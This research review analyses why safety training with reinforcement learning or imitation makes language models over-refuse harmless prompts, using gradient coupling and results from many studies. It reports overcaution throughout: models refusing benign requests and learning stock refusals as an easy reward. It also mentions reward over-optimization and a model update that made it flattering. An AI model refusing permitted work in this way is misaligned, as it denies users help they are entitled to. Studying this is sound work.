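Experiments that vary beta in safety training measure refusals of harmful prompts more often than over-refusal. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models toward their own most confident responses, without a safety judge. Since the models were more confident when refusing harmful requests than when complying, the training mostly reinforced refusals. The researchers then tested the models on harmful requests disguised by 20 kinds of attack.

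| Beta | Attacked requests that the model resisted |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 99.1% |
| 0.005 | 98.3% |
| 0.01 | 93.6% |

A smaller beta made the model refuse more, as the theory predicts. At a beta of 0.0001, the model also lost 5.6 points on a reasoning test and 3.7 on a programming test, which Shen and colleagues interpret as overfitting to refusal patterns. They report that longer training made models occasionally refuse harmless questions, but they don't give refusal rates for harmless prompts at each beta. The model could have lost points because it refused questions, reasoned worse, or both.

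The exponential formula predicts a much stronger effect than Shen and colleagues observed. Their reward was minus the entropy, which measures uncertainty about the next token. In one of their models, harmful responses had an average entropy 0.68 higher than safe ones. At a beta of 0.01, this gap would multiply the odds of a safe response by more than 10²⁹, yet the model still complied with 6.4% of the attacked requests. The formula describes the result of training to completion, but they trained for only 30 steps. Stopping early may therefore limit refusals more than the penalty does.

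*Safety Instincts* also does not test a conventional safety reward. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) varies beta in safety training, but measures the safety reward after the model is later fine-tuned on another task. Smaller betas gave higher safety rewards, which could mean more refusals, better answers, or both.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a student model to match a teacher by minimizing the divergence between them. Over-refusal was 10.25% with KL(teacher ‖ student), 8.49% with KL(student ‖ teacher) and 6.41% with an equal mixture. So the supposedly mode-seeking direction, KL(student ‖ teacher), produced less over-refusal than its opposite. These results don't show which direction works better as a penalty, because the student here learns when to refuse by minimizing the divergence,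 whereas a KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.

Outside safety, a larger beta can reduce performance. *PrAg-PO* (2026) trained models on math with a beta of 0.04, which delayed training collapse but gave considerably lower accuracy than the method the paper proposes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied beta in a summarization task and argues that the penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction. This suggests that in safety training, a beta large enough to block the drift toward refusing would also slow the learning of careful answers.

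A developer can still use the measured divergence to calculate the most that the refusal rate could have changed. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies a standard inequality to any label between 0 and 1 that a judge assigns to responses. If the average KL(policy ‖ reference) is κ, the average label can change by at most √(κ/2). With refusals labeled 1 and other responses 0, a divergence of 0.02 limits the change in the refusal rate to 10 percentage points, but a divergence of 2 or more gives no useful limit.

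The guarantee holds only for the prompts and context on which the developer measures the divergence. Low divergence on harmful prompts doesn't limit how much more often the policy refuses harmless ones, which is one reason to apply the KL penalty to harmless prompts instead.

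## How refusal spreads from harmful to harmless prompts

A drift toward refusing does little damage if it affects only harmful prompts. Premise 4 is that it also affects harmless ones, including prompts that never appear in training.

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a training step that makes it more likely to refuse when someone asks how to kill a person can also change its response when someone asks how to kill a Python process.

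### Coupling between prompts

*Coupling* is how far a training update on one prompt changes the model's behavior on another. Let xᵢ be the log-odds of refusing prompt i, meaning the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of answering. Let gᵢ be the gradient of xᵢ, the direction in which the weights must move to raise it fastest. If the rollouts for prompt i push xᵢ with strength Pᵢ and the learning rate is η, a small step changes the log-odds of refusing prompt j by about

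$$\Delta x_j \approx \eta\,P_i\,\langle g_i, g_j\rangle$$

The inner product ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It is large when the same weight changes would make the model refuse both prompts, and near zero when refusing them depends on different weights. Dividing it by ⟨gᵢ, gᵢ⟩ gives a relative coupling. At 1, the update changes the model's tendency to refuse both prompts equally, and at 0 it has no effect on the second prompt.

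Harmless prompts outside the training set have no rollouts, so training changes how the model treats them only through coupling. Suppose training raises the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 50% to 99%, and the model initially refuses 1% of the harmless ones. If the coupling stays constant, the formula gives these results.

| Relative coupling | Harmless prompts refused after training |
|---|---|
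| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 39% |

Weak coupling therefore does little harm, and premise 4 depends on how strong the coupling is for the prompts that users actually send.

### Harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, estimated this kind of similarity for harmful prompts, ordinary prompts and borderline prompts, which are harmless but look harmful. They used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, and trained on 20,000 ordinary instructions paired with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals.

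The similarity between harmful and borderline prompts was particularly high and changed little during training, so fine-tuning didn't teach the model to treat the two separately. The estimate used 25 prompts of each kind and only the first token of each response, which largely determines whether a model refuses. It also measured only how much an update on one prompt changes the output for another, so a high value is consistent with refusals spreading but doesn't show by itself that the output moves toward refusing.

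As training made the three models refuse more harmful prompts, they also refused more borderline ones. By the end, each refused more than 20% of the borderline prompts.

The effect was weaker on ordinary prompts. In the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), the probability of a stock refusal to "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms" reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training. This figure is the probability the model gave to a list of refusal phrases on that one prompt, not the share of prompts it refused. The same probability fluctuated only slightly in the two larger models.

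To test whether the similarity causes over-refusal, Lu and colleagues added a short stage before the safety training. This stage separated the model's middle-layer representations of 250 borderline prompts from those of 500 harmful prompts, which also made the two groups' gradients less similar. They then ran the same safety training as before. The table shows how many prompts from OR-Bench, a set of borderline prompts not used in either stage, the models answered afterward.

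| Training | 7-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training alone | 34% | 59% |
| Borderline prompts added to the safety training | 53% | 59% |
| Representations pushed apart first | 71% | 85% |

Safe responses to harmful prompts fell by only one or two percentage points from the first row to the last. This is good evidence that coupling causes part of the over-refusal. Exposure to borderline prompts doesn't explain the whole gain, because adding such prompts directly to the safety training helped less.

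Harmless wording can connect two prompts, just as an alarming word such as "kill" can. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines the wording left in a training prompt after the explicitly harmful words are removed. For example, deleting "a bomb" from "Write a step-by-step guide to building a bomb" leaves a phrase that could begin a request about bookshelves. In the models' internal representations, the benign requests they refused were closer to this leftover wording than the benign requests they accepted were. A developer who tests only prompts with alarming words could therefore miss some of the spread.

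### A shared direction for refusals

Over-refusal can persist even when the training data includes borderline prompts with good answers. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined the gradients to find out why. They also used supervised fine-tuning, with 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 borderline prompts.

The gradients for harmful prompts were so similar that ten directions captured most of their total squared size. The researchers call the space these directions span the refusal subspace. The gradients are similar partly because refusals share their wording. In one model, the ten strongest directions captured 29% of the gradients' squared size for ordinary prompts with helpful answers, and 57% when the same prompts were paired with refusals. For harmful prompts with the same refusals, the share was 78%, so shared wording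 doesn't explain all of the similarity.

They then asked whether an update on harmful prompts would make the model favor refusing a borderline prompt. For each borderline prompt, they defined a margin m as the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of a helpful answer. Let g′ be the loss gradient for the refusal, g the loss gradient for the helpful answer, and ḡ the average loss gradient on harmful prompts. One step on the harmful prompts changes the margin by about

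$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\langle g' - g,\ \bar g\rangle = \eta\,(A + R)$$

Here A is the contribution from inside the refusal subspace and R is the contribution from outside it. The margin rises if learning to refuse harmful prompts resembles learning to refuse the borderline prompt more than learning to answer it. For the margin to rise, it is sufficient that A is greater than the absolute value of R.

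Across three models and five training epochs, this condition held for 70.3% to 83.7% of the borderline prompts. Those figures are a lower bound on how often the formula predicts a rise, because the margin also rises when A and R are both positive and R is larger. But the correlation between the predicted changes and the changes after an actual step was only 0.24 to 0.37. Coupling thus predicts the direction of the change for most prompts, but predicts its size much less well. Chen, Hao and colleagues caution that their analysis doesn't establish coupling as the only cause of over-refusal.

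Other updates can also outweigh the effect of harmful prompts. After ordinary fine-tuning on all 500 prompts, the average margin on new borderline prompts fell from between 0.16 and 0.22 to about −0.09. The model had moved toward answering them overall, even though the harmful prompts pushed it toward refusing most of them.

Giving the harmful prompts less weight reduces the model's tendency to refuse harmless ones, but also makes it less safe. When the researchers halved that weight for one model, it answered 97% of the prompts in one borderline test set instead of 92%. Its score on JailbreakBench, a test of harmful requests, fell from 96% to 86%.

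### From imitation to reinforcement learning

If h is the probability that the model refuses a prompt, supervised fine-tuning on a supplied refusal raises the log-odds of refusing in proportion to 1 − h, so the effect is strongest when the model never refuses. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation changes the log-odds, on average, in proportion to h(1 − h) times the difference between the rewards for refusing and answering, so it has no effect when the model never refuses.

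The inner product ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ appears for both supervised training and reinforcement learning. The first-order formula therefore predicts that if both methods raise refusals on harmful prompts by the same amount, refusals will spread to harmless prompts by about the same amount. The supervised experiments are thus relevant to reinforcement learning, though their refusal rates may not carry over.

*CHASE* (2026), which applies GRPO and then supervised training, describes ordinary helpful examples as unnecessary for preventing over-refusal during GRPO but critical during the supervised stage. One possible explanation is that GRPO changed the model little. The model already mostly refused direct harmful requests and mostly complied with disguised ones, so many groups of sampled responses would have contained only refusals or only compliant answers. GRPO would then have made few effective updates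 on harmful prompts that could spread refusal to harmless ones.

### When learning about bugs spoils judgments of correct code

The most direct measurements of coupling under GRPO come from Bottman and Oblomkov, whose models judged whether short Python programs contained bugs. Half of the programs were correct. A verdict of "correct" earned a reward b even if the program was buggy. A verdict of "buggy" had to include an input meant to make the program fail, and earned r if the program failed on that input and nothing otherwise.

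On buggy programs alone, the payoff threshold from the earlier comparison applies: reporting a bug earns more on average when pr/b is above 1, where p is the rate at which the model's inputs work. But the correct programs also push the model toward saying "correct", and coupling carries this push over to the buggy ones. For a buggy program outside the current batch, the expected step favors reporting the bug only when

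$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa, \qquad \kappa = s\,\frac{W_{\text{correct}}}{W_{\text{buggy}}}$$

The success rate p̃ gives more weight to programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. W is the sum of h(1 − h) over all programs of one kind, where h is now the probability that the model says "buggy". A program adds 1/4 if the model gives each verdict half the time, and nothing if the model always gives the same one. s is the coupling from correct to buggy programs, relative to the coupling among buggy programs.

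The measured value of s was 0.89 in one code model and 0.99 in the other, so an update on a correct program moved the verdict on a buggy program almost as much as an update on another buggy program did. The pull κ was close to 1, so the payoff ratio pr/b had to exceed about 2.1 for bug reports to increase from the first step. At a ratio of 1.25, bug reports therefore fell at first, then partly recovered because κ shrank as the model settled on the correct programs.

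Coupling also works in the other direction. If the reward for reporting bugs is large enough, the push from the buggy programs outweighs the opposing push from the correct ones, and the model starts calling correct programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated from the measured couplings that this would happen above a payoff ratio of about 2.15 to 2.2. They tested the prediction with one run per model at ratios of 2 and 3.

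| Training | Correct programs called correct | Buggy programs called buggy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80% and 74% | 66% and 65% |
| Ratio of 2 | 79% and 78% | 74% and 66% |
| Ratio of 3 | 45% and 52% | 93% and 87% |

A higher reward for finding bugs produced more bug reports, but many of the extra reports were false. The ceiling depends on how much the opposite verdict earns when it is correct. In the logic puzzles, where a valid proof earned more than an unproved claim, the calculated ceiling was about 4, and the researchers saw at most a small effect at the ratios they tried.

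They also trained one of the code models only on buggy programs, at a ratio of 1.25. It called 42% of correct programs correct after ten steps, 2% after twenty and none after thirty. By then it called every buggy program buggy, so a developer who tested only buggy programs would have seen a perfect score. When the training set included correct programs, the same model at the same ratio called 97% of correct programs correct after 100 steps. The run on buggy programs had a KL penalty (beta = 0.001), but it applied only to responses about those programs.

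Safety training on harmful prompts alone is like training a model to detect bugs using only buggy programs. The model is rewarded for refusing, just as the bug detector is rewarded for answering "buggy", and nothing rewards it for answering harmless prompts because training includes none. Kim and colleagues trained a model only on harmful prompts, and it deflected a harmless question about how to shoot a goal in football.

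The code experiment is an analogy, and it probably exaggerates the effect. Each buggy program was a correct program with a single edit, and the model began every response with one of two verdicts. Most harmful and harmless requests differ far more than those programs did. A coupling near 1 is more plausible for "how to kill a person" and "how to kill a Python process" than for a question about bombs and one about hurricanes. The code result also comes from a single run.

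### What could weaken the spread

A model that represents harmful and borderline prompts differently has a basis for treating them differently. The evidence on whether current models represent them differently is mixed. Chen, Hao and colleagues plotted the representations of two models in two dimensions. The two kinds of prompts were visibly separate at a middle layer and increasingly overlapped in later ones, though such a plot can hide differences that exist in the full representation. Lu and colleagues used an algorithm to sort XSTest prompts into two clusters by their representations. The clusters matched the true labels less than 76% of the time at every layer, compared with 55% for calling every prompt harmful. An algorithm that learned from labeled examples might have done better.

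A model can clearly distinguish two kinds of prompt internally and still respond to both the same way. Before reinforcement learning on the easier logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov could tell from their model's internal state which conclusions followed, with 99% accuracy, yet the coupling between the two kinds of puzzle was 1.03. Even in runs where the model ended up giving the same verdict on everything, its internal state still distinguished conclusions that followed from those that didn't. To keep refusal from spreading, a weight change must affect the model's decision to refuse differently on harmful and harmless prompts. The extra training stage of Lu and colleagues may have worked because it also made the gradients less similar.

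Reasoning before answering might help for the same reason. Given two similar prompts, a model might first write that one user wants to stop a program and that the other wants to hurt someone. The gradients when it then decides whether to refuse could be less alike than they would be immediately after the prompts. None of these coupling measurements tested this, and allowing the model to reason wasn't enough in Kim and colleagues' harmful-only run, where responses became very short. They later mixed in harmless prompts, partly to encourage reasoning, and report that the model then reasoned on harmful prompts too, so coupling can spread useful behavior as well as refusals.

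Harmless prompts in the batch also push back directly, provided that good answers to them earn more than refusals. Applied to refusals, the formula for the code models predicts that refusals of harmless prompts will rise when

$$s'\,W_{\text{harmful}}\,d_{\text{harmful}} > W_{\text{harmless}}\,d_{\text{harmless}}$$

Here s′ is the coupling from harmful to harmless prompts, relative to the coupling among harmless ones. d is the average reward advantage of the right kind of response, which is a refusal for harmful prompts and an answer for harmless ones. W is again the sum of h(1 − h), where h is the probability of refusing.

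Suppose the batch contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the two advantages are equal, and the model refuses half of its rollouts on harmful prompts. With a coupling of 0.9, the refusal rate on harmless prompts would rise until it leveled off at 34%. With a coupling of 0.3, it would level off at 8%. As the refusal rate on harmful prompts rose to 99%, the 34% level would fall to about 1%. Some over-refusal could therefore be temporary, like the early drop in bug reports.

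Harmful and harmless prompts can still affect each other when they are mixed in training. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* trained a small reasoning model with GRPO on both kinds and rewarded helpfulness on the harmless ones. It still attributes worse over-refusal to the KL penalty, because both kinds had to share one KL budget.

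## Refusal rates measured during safety training

The coupling measurements predict that a model trained to refuse harmful prompts will also start refusing some harmless ones. Most published results compare refusals of harmless prompts only before and after training, so they give just the net change. Counting refusals at regular intervals during training also shows when they rise and whether they fall again.

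### Two reports from 2022

In April 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that many early versions of a chat assistant answered any even slightly sensitive question with the same exaggerated reply, such as advice to seek therapy or other professional help. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness. They found this unsurprising, because a model can score well on hostile prompts just by recognizing and declining them, which is easier to learn than being helpful.

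Lambert reproduces a measurement of over-optimization from the same paper. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one for reinforcement learning. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other, which shows that the policy had begun to exploit flaws in the model it was trained on. The scores covered preferences in general, so they don't show whether overrating refusals was one of those flaws.

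*Constitutional AI*, published by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues in December 2022, reports human ratings of models over the course of training. The harmlessness ratings of a policy trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness rose, then fell late in training. The researchers suspected that the policy had become more evasive, which would have lowered its ratings because they had told raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The same policy's scores might have kept rising with different instructions to the raters or under a pure safety reward.

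### Curves over training steps

Kim and colleagues trained a model on harmful prompts alone for about 175 steps. The mean reward climbed to 0.9993, and the average response shrank to about 348 tokens. They did not plot the refusal rate, but they took the drop in length and a set of sample responses as signs that the model was refusing.

Length is a rough proxy for refusal. A stock apology takes about ten tokens, so most of a 348-token response must be something else, probably the reasoning before the answer. Kim and colleagues also measured a model that was trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts and hadn't collapsed. Its responses averaged 455 tokens on requests for hate speech and 1,066 tokens on requests for advice that it might not be qualified to give. The model trained only on harmful prompts averaged 348 tokens, about a quarter less than 455. These two averages come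 from different prompts, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that length alone wouldn't have revealed the problem. The sample responses are better evidence, though they don't give a rate.

In a more systematic experiment, models were trained on five mixtures of 2,000 prompts, of which 10% to 90% were harmful. As the harmful share increased, the models refused more of the safe XSTest prompts and reasoned more briefly. Because the total was fixed, each added harmful prompt replaced a harmless one for which a helpful answer would have been rewarded. The trend therefore reflects weaker training to help as well as stronger training to refuse.

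*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* plots how helpful a model's answers to harmless prompts were during training. In one setup, the model was rewarded on harmful prompts for reasoning harmfully and then answering safely, and on harmless prompts for being helpful. The safety of its answers leveled off early, but its helpfulness on harmless prompts kept declining. The researchers attribute the decline to the reward for harmful reasoning, which also made the reasoning on harmless prompts more harmful, so the result isn't clear evidence of how an ordinary safety reward affects helpfulness. A helpfulness score can also fall without any rise in refusals.

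The closest thing to a training curve for refusals comes from supervised fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues tracked the probability of a stock refusal and report that over-refusal emerges early in training. A researcher who measured only the finished model could miss a temporary rise like the one they saw on a question about hurricanes.

*Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (2026) tracks a similar fallback step by step during training on a visual task. The model gets an image and a description, and must either locate the object or report that the image doesn't contain it. Under plain GRPO, accuracy on missing objects gradually overtook accuracy on objects that were present, and the model became much worse at locating objects. "No such object" works as a fallback because the same answer is right for every missing object, while the model has to work out a location for each image. Supervised training on the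 same task drifted in the same direction, so this isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

### Four models before and after GRPO

The clearest before-and-after figures for safety training come from Chen and colleagues, who applied plain GRPO to four reasoning models. They tested each model on the safe prompts in XSTest and on harmful prompts from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. Automatic classifiers identified refusals and harmful responses. The table averages the harmful-response rates over the three harmful-prompt sets.

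| Starting model | Harmful responses, before and after | Safe XSTest prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.0% → 13.0% | 0.4% → 25.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.9% → 30.8% | 1.2% → 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% → 20.0% | 0.4% → 2.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8% → 33.0% | 0.8% → 0.8% |

The safe half of XSTest has 250 prompts, so the first model went from refusing 1 prompt to refusing 64. The second went from 3 to 16. Qwen3-8B went from 1 to 5, a change small enough to be chance. Chen and colleagues report only one figure for each model and method, so we can't tell how much the results would vary between repeated runs. The variation could be considerable, since in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, checkpoints differed both within a training run and between runs, and the researchers averaged the weights of four runs to get a more stable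 model.

Over-refusal rose most where harmful responses fell most, as coupling predicts. The low over-refusal of the Qwen3 models therefore isn't much of a success, because models that learn little about refusing harmful prompts have little refusal to extend to harmless ones. Qwen3-4B became slightly less safe on average, since its rate of harmful responses on StrongREJECT rose from 8% to 32%, outweighing the fall in the other two rates.

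Four models are too few to establish this pattern, especially since the two with the largest changes belong to the same family. The DeepSeek models also initially complied with more than half of the harmful prompts, so they had more to learn. A better test would use the same starting model and vary how much it learns.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a version of GRPO that discards rollout pairs with similar advantages, and the model then refused 10.2% of the safe XSTest prompts. When they also trained it to imitate safe responses to harmful prompts, it refused 14.4%. Both versions were much safer than plain GRPO, according to the published average error rates, so the comparison appears to support the idea that over-refusal increases as a model learns more about safety.

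But one of those averages seems too low. In the main results, the average covers the three harmful-response rates and the refusal rate on XSTest. If one of those four rates is 14.4%, the average must be at least 3.6%, but the paper reports 2.36%. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the researchers calculated this average differently from the one in the main results. The over-refusal rates may still be right, but it is unclear how much safer the two versions were.

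Changing the algorithm had almost no effect on over-refusal when it didn't make the model much safer. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with three GRPO variants designed to handle vanishing advantages or similar problems, and with a combination of imitation and GRPO. In all four cases, over-refusal was between 1.6% and 2.4% (four to six prompts), and harmful responses remained common.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, the model that over-refused most, also got worse at tasks unrelated to safety. Its average score on four reasoning tests fell from 67.7% to 63.3%, and its score on AIME, a math test, fell from 47.5% to 37.9%. Both Qwen3 models improved slightly on average. Refusals probably don't explain the DeepSeek model's lower math score, since math problems don't sound dangerous. The extra refusals may have been part of a broader disruption of that model.

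Chen and colleagues don't specify which reward or mix of prompts the plain GRPO runs used, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the cause than the figures might suggest. If the four runs used only harmful prompts and a yes-or-no safety reward, as the preliminary study did, they test a pure safety reward directly. If they included harmless prompts and a reward for useful answers, over-refusal rose to 25.6% despite that incentive to answer, which would be more worrying.

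The KL penalty apparently didn't prevent the rise either. Chen and colleagues list a coefficient of 1.0 for the basic GRPO objective, a thousand times what Kim and colleagues used. If the plain GRPO runs used that value on harmful prompts only, the penalty would have limited changes on those prompts but not on XSTest.

### Imitating refusals

Over-refusal is at least as common after supervised training on written responses as after reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues trained the same four models to imitate direct refusals. The table compares the results with those of plain GRPO.

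| Starting model | Safe XSTest prompts refused: GRPO | Safe XSTest prompts refused: imitation | Harmful responses: GRPO | Harmful responses: imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 25.6% | 50.0% | 13.0% | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 6.4% | 43.6% | 30.8% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.0% | 37.6% | 20.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 32.0% | 33.0% | 24.2% |

For both DeepSeek models, imitation led to more refusals of harmless prompts and more harmful responses than GRPO did. For Qwen3-8B, imitation reduced harmful responses only slightly more than GRPO did, but the model refused 94 harmless prompts instead of five.

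*Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports an even larger effect. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, without any reward, on its own refusals of political requests. After four passes through the data, the model refused 85% of the political requests, up from 9%. The training also made it safer on other subjects, cutting its rate of unsafe responses in a broader test from 26% to 0.1%. But the refusals spread to harmless requests too, rising from 2% to 74% on the safe prompts in XSTest.

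The two studies also differ on the untrained Qwen3-8B, which refused 2% of the safe XSTest prompts in *Safety for Whom?* and 0.4% in Chen and colleagues' test. This gap is as large as the rise that Chen and colleagues measured after GRPO. Differences this small can come from how the researchers sampled responses or recognized refusals.

The wording of the refusals makes a large difference. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares three kinds of example responses to harmful prompts: a statement of refusal alone, a rationale for not helping alone, and both together. The table shows how many harmless XSTest prompts two models answered for each kind.

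| Content of the examples | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement only | 58% | 52% |
| Rationale only | 81% | 72% |
| Both | 52% | 49% |

Giving a rationale without the refusal statement helped, but giving both did not. This fits the earlier finding that a model easily learns any reply that is always the same. A rationale has to refer to what is wrong with a particular request, so it transfers less easily to a question about stopping a Python process. Leaving out the refusal statement reduced safety only slightly. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 6% of one set of malicious requests after seeing rationales and 1% after seeing bare refusals, and with 6% of another set in both cases.

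Some supervised methods can make a model much safer with almost no over-refusal. Chen and colleagues also tested ThinkSafe, which trains a model on its own safe responses. After this training, the two Qwen3 models gave harmful responses to about 6% of harmful prompts and refused 1.2% and 2.8% of the safe XSTest prompts.

The results for imitation weaken the argument that reinforcement learning is the main cause of over-refusal. They also suggest that an overcautious model may have learned to refuse too much before reinforcement learning began, since developers often train models on written refusals first.

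### Comparing the two methods on the same task

*CHASE* used both methods in sequence on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first stage used GRPO on harmful prompts alone. A response that complied earned 0, and a refusal earned between 0.55 and 1, depending on how well it explained the reason for refusing and offered a constructive alternative. About half of the prompts were disguised requests that the original model always answered. After GRPO, the model refused 48% of these disguised requests. Imitation in the second stage made those refusals more consistent. Half of the examples in that stage were ordinary requests with helpful answers.

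The researchers gave two reasons for leaving harmless prompts out of the GRPO stage. The model already earned a reward of about 0.8 on these prompts, so the researchers expected them to provide almost no learning signal. They also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and expected the frozen original weights to preserve helpfulness.

Neither reason is convincing. Harmless prompts provide little signal while the model answers all of them, but training on them would discourage refusals once refusals began to spread. Chen and colleagues also used LoRA, which keeps the original weights frozen, and one of their models still refused a quarter of the safe XSTest prompts.

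The finished CHASE model refused none of 100 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset, though with a sample of that size the true refusal rate could be as high as 3%. But it refused 55.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Among these, it answered 96% of questions about public figures' privacy and 76% of requests for definitions, but only 24% of prompts with figurative language and 8% of those in which a game or story made a dangerous-sounding request safe.

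The disguised requests in training often used fiction and role-play, so the model seems to have learned to refuse that kind of framing. The paper defends this as a reasonable tradeoff, since many real attacks use the same framing. A test on ordinary requests would not have revealed this refusal pattern. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, so training damaged more than its handling of borderline prompts. All of these scores describe the model after both training stages, so they don't show how much of the over-refusal came from GRPO.

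In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) compared reinforcement learning and imitation more directly by using the same prompts for both. They used the responses in STAR-1, a safety dataset with written reasoning, for imitation. For reinforcement learning, they discarded those responses and scored the model's own with a general-purpose reward model. They then measured how often each model refused the harmful requests in AIR-Bench, a test based on regulations and company policies.

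| Starting model | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 26% | 59% | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 51% | 58% |

Reinforcement learning produced seven percentage points more refusals with both models, all of them desired refusals of harmful requests. Jia and colleagues report better or nearly unchanged scores on math and science tests after reinforcement learning, but these tests contain few prompts that look dangerous, so the results don't show which method leads to more over-refusal. Chen and colleagues tested models that imitated STAR-1 and found that a DeepSeek model of the same size refused 2.4% of the safe XSTest prompts, while Qwen3-8B refused 6.8%. The corresponding rates for Jia and colleagues' reinforcement-learning models could be higher or lower.

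In Chen and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, reinforcement learning caused about twice as much over-refusal as imitation of careful responses, at nearly equal safety. After imitating the careful responses in STAR-1, the model gave harmful responses to 14% of harmful prompts and refused 12% of the safe XSTest prompts. After plain GRPO, those rates were 13% and 25.6%. Imitating direct refusals caused twice as much over-refusal as GRPO.

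Kim and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they trained on both harmful and harmless prompts. They gave each method the same prompts and about the same amount of computation. For imitation, they used responses from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. Reinforcement learning produced better combinations of safety and compliance than imitation, even when they removed the reasoning from its responses.

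The proportion of harmful prompts also had little effect on models trained by imitation, while models trained with reinforcement learning became noticeably safer and more prone to refuse as that proportion rose. This sensitivity may explain part of the disagreement between studies. Reinforcement learning can find a better balance than imitation when the mixture of prompts is good, but when all the prompts are harmful, nothing stops the model from refusing too much.

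### The influence of the starting model

Chen and colleagues reported over-refusal rates from 0.8% to 25.6% in models trained with the same method, so the method alone can't explain the rates. The starting models differed in size, architecture and earlier training, and any of these could have affected the results.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two versions of a model that received different data near the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It calls them the web branch and the safety branch. Both went through supervised training, then GRPO training on computing greatest common divisors. Each branch reached about 59% accuracy over three runs.

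The web branch's refusal rate fell by 16.9 percentage points during this training, and the safety branch's fell by 6.1. A second arithmetic task gave a similar result. Two models can therefore learn the same task equally well and still differ considerably in how much their refusal rates change.

The experiment also shows that reinforcement learning doesn't increase refusals by itself. The reward depended only on correct arithmetic, and refusals declined as a side effect. A drift toward refusing therefore needs something in the reward or the data that favors it. The experiment didn't test whether the safety branch would also learn refusals faster under a safety reward. A model whose refusals persist through arithmetic training might start over-refusing sooner in safety training, or it might have less to learn because it already refuses harmful requests.

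A supervised stage just before reinforcement learning can also change how often the model refuses at the start. Kim and colleagues first trained their model on about 3,600 examples of reasoning and answers, all for harmful prompts. This considerably reduced its refusals of harmless prompts and made it slightly safer. Training on harmful prompts doesn't have to teach refusal, as long as the example responses offer something else. In one of their examples, someone asks how to beat up a bigger opponent, and the response discusses how to handle a conflict with a stronger person instead of apologizing.

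Kim and colleagues also tried a heavier version of this stage, with a higher learning rate and twice as many passes through the data. Starting reinforcement learning from that model produced a narrower range of outcomes and a worse balance between safety and compliance. They attribute this to a lack of variety in the model's responses, an explanation that fits the theory of why learning slows near saturation.

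### Labeling rules and a cautious period

Lambert calls it "inaccurate" to blame the training method for the notorious refusals of 2023. He points to developers' rules for collecting data, and adds that results also vary around the developer's original goals. In *Lecture 9* of the same textbook's course, Lambert attributes the refusals largely to "an overly cautious period of development", when safety was one of the few things developers could reliably steer with this kind of training.

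The way developers build preference data makes this plausible. *How RLHF works, part 2*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, explains that when a model shouldn't answer a request, the data marks refusal as better than compliance. For borderline requests, such as those in XSTest, developers can give refusals less weight. A reward model trained on this data learns from the labels which refusals to reward. If the labels favor refusing a question about killing a Python process, a policy that refuses it has learned what the developer asked for rather than drifted from it.

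Kim and colleagues' five mixtures partly support Lambert, because changing only the training prompts changed how often the model refused. The difference between Chen and colleagues' models is harder to explain this way. Unless they chose different data for each model, which they don't report, the same labeling rules led to almost no over-refusal in one model and a great deal in another.

The two explanations can also both be true, since labeling rules determine which responses earn a high reward and the optimizer determines how strongly the policy moves toward them. Lambert's lecture lists over-refusal among the typical signs of an over-optimized model. It also discusses an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. A reward based on users' feedback had outweighed the main rewards, and Lambert suspects that reinforcement learning always optimizes whichever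 objective is easiest to improve. The argument that safety rewards push models toward refusing relies on a similar assumption, that refusing is the easy way to earn those rewards.

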